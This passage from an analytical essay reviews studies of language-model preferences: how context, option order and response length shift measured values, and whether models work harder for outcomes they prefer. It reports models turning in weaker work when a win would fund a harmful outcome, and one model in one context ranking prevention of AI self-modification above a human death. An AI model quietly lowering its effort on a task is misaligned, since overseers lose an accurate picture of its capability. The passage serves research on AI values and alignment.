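A model that talks sociably but reverses its answer on the questionnaire may differ from Juliet. Her conflicting reactions are all about intelligence and race, while the model's reversed answer may have nothing to do with conversation. The reversal shows that the model lacks one disposition in the cluster, which is to describe itself consistently on this test. It doesn't show that the model has a reserved side. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include feelings, and nobody knows whether a model has any, so the model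 may match only the outward part of a stereotype.

Schwitzgebel allows for exceptions when something interferes with a disposition, as when a frightened person denies what they believe. A preference for certain letters might count as interference if it affected only questionnaires. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found large position biases in several models even when they had to choose between two tasks and then complete the one they picked. The researchers randomized the positions and estimated the bias separately so that it wouldn't distort their rankings. Position could still influence which task a model went on to do, so the bias seems to be part of its behaviour and not only a flaw in how it describes itself.

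Both accounts therefore direct attention to the same evidence, which is how well a measured preference predicts what a model does in other settings.

### Choosing a country for a news article or a vlog

Some researchers think a model's traits exist only relative to a context. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that personality scores varied widely between repeated tests and with changes to the input. It proposes describing a model's personality as a distribution that changes with the situation rather than as a fixed set of traits.

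A researcher could use this view to explain any effect of format by calling the change a new context. To be testable, the view has to predict that answers stay steady as long as the context stays the same. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) partly tests this by prompting models to take four perspectives and shuffling the answer options 50 times within each. On a values questionnaire, the models that were easier to steer towards a perspective also tended to be less affected by option order. On a personality questionnaire, there was no clear relationship.

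*CAPE* (2025) reports that seven models generally answered personality questions more consistently when earlier conversation was included. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception when the instructions were reworded, as was Llama 3.1 8B when the randomness of sampling changed. The overall result fits the idea that context helps define a character, but models could also become more consistent by copying their earlier answers.

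The largest test varies the task a model is doing when it makes a choice, which *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) calls the deployment context. Five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The paper compares these choices with those the models made under a neutral prompt that mentioned no such task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B, and they made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

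In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were more objective, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They differed significantly in 37 percent of these tests, and in 31 percent of the tests on the more objective questions.

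Option order can't explain this result, because the researchers used only the choices that stayed the same in both orders, about 80 percent of the total. They also checked the effects of paraphrasing and temperature on one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

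The figure for temperature is about what chance alone would produce, since the test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

All five models also changed in the same direction, ranking poorer countries in the "Global South" higher than usual in the vlog scripts and richer countries in the "Global North" higher than usual with the neutral prompt. Researchers usually measure a model's default preferences with a neutral prompt, but here it gave results near one end of the range. A researcher who used only that prompt would have overestimated how strongly the models favour richer countries across these tasks.

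The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' study with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and changes to AI systems. In each context, the models compared every pair of outcomes ten times in each order, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

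Some of these changes involved serious matters. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also divided one outcome's utility by another's to see how much more the model valued the first. For the typical pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if they differed only by chance, and a ratio can change greatly when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The 2.47 figure also isn't directly comparable to Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which give the numbers of lives that have equal utility.

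Trhlik and colleagues conclude that measured preferences belong to a model in a particular context, not to the model in general. This is convincing for exact values, but the correlation of 0.96 also supports part of Mazeika and colleagues' case. The models' broad priorities, such as saving lives over receiving money, persisted across very different tasks.

The experiment can't show whether the models' values changed or only their idea of what the user wanted. Unlike a new option label, a new task can be a good reason to give a different answer. The vlog script required the model to speak as the user, and a speechwriter can make different arguments for different clients without changing their own opinions. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two explanations. Researchers could do so by asking the model, in each context, what it would choose and what it thinks the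 user would choose.

The values a model appears to hold can also depend on the length of its response. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of one's hospitality. They inferred each model's values first from the action it chose, then from longer responses in which they asked it to put the arguments for its preferred values first. The two sets of values correlated only weakly, and responses with 5 arguments also gave different results from those with 10 or 20. Models trained to follow instructions were somewhat more consistent than base models. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and may not have ordered their arguments as instructed, which could explain some of the mismatch.

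### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models make an effort to get what they prefer, as people usually do. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, first chose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and government policies. Utilities fitted to these choices correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly consistent.

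The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking for half of the texts and from the bottom third for the other half. Three AI judges compared the texts in pairs, in both orders and without seeing the outcomes at stake.

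If the preferences motivated the models, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The researchers also ran comparisons to check that the models could vary their quality and that the judges would notice:

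| First text | Second text | First text won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task | Told it is "skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

Telling the models to make an effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations, so neither the tasks nor the judges can explain the lack of an effect. The models also had room to improve, since their texts for preferred outcomes were no better than those written under the ordinary prompt, which the effort instruction had easily outperformed. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

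These results are strong evidence against a large effect on the quality of these texts, although a small one remains possible. They are weaker evidence that the preferences have no influence on behaviour. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the purpose, so a model might work equally hard for outcomes it ranks differently, as a good translator does for different clients. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. But they can't have ignored such promises completely, because their work got worse when the promised outcome was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so the decline may come from that training and not from the models' own rankings.

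Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Their effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Measured preferences therefore seem to predict a model's other choices and recommendations better than they predict its effort.

On Dennett's account, we can reasonably say that a model prefers one charity to another if this predicts its advice, but we shouldn't use that preference to predict how hard it will work for the charity. Schwitzgebel's account would treat this as an in-between case of wanting, because the model chooses and recommends the outcome as someone who wanted it would, but doesn't make the extra effort. This case is closer to Juliet's than the reversed answer about conversations is, because all the behaviour concerns the same outcome.

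Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires of the kind that motivate animals, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The conclusion about motivation fits their results well, but the conclusion about safety is too broad. A model that ranks applications for emergency aid can treat people unfairly through its rankings, even if it makes no special effort to bring about the outcome it prefers.
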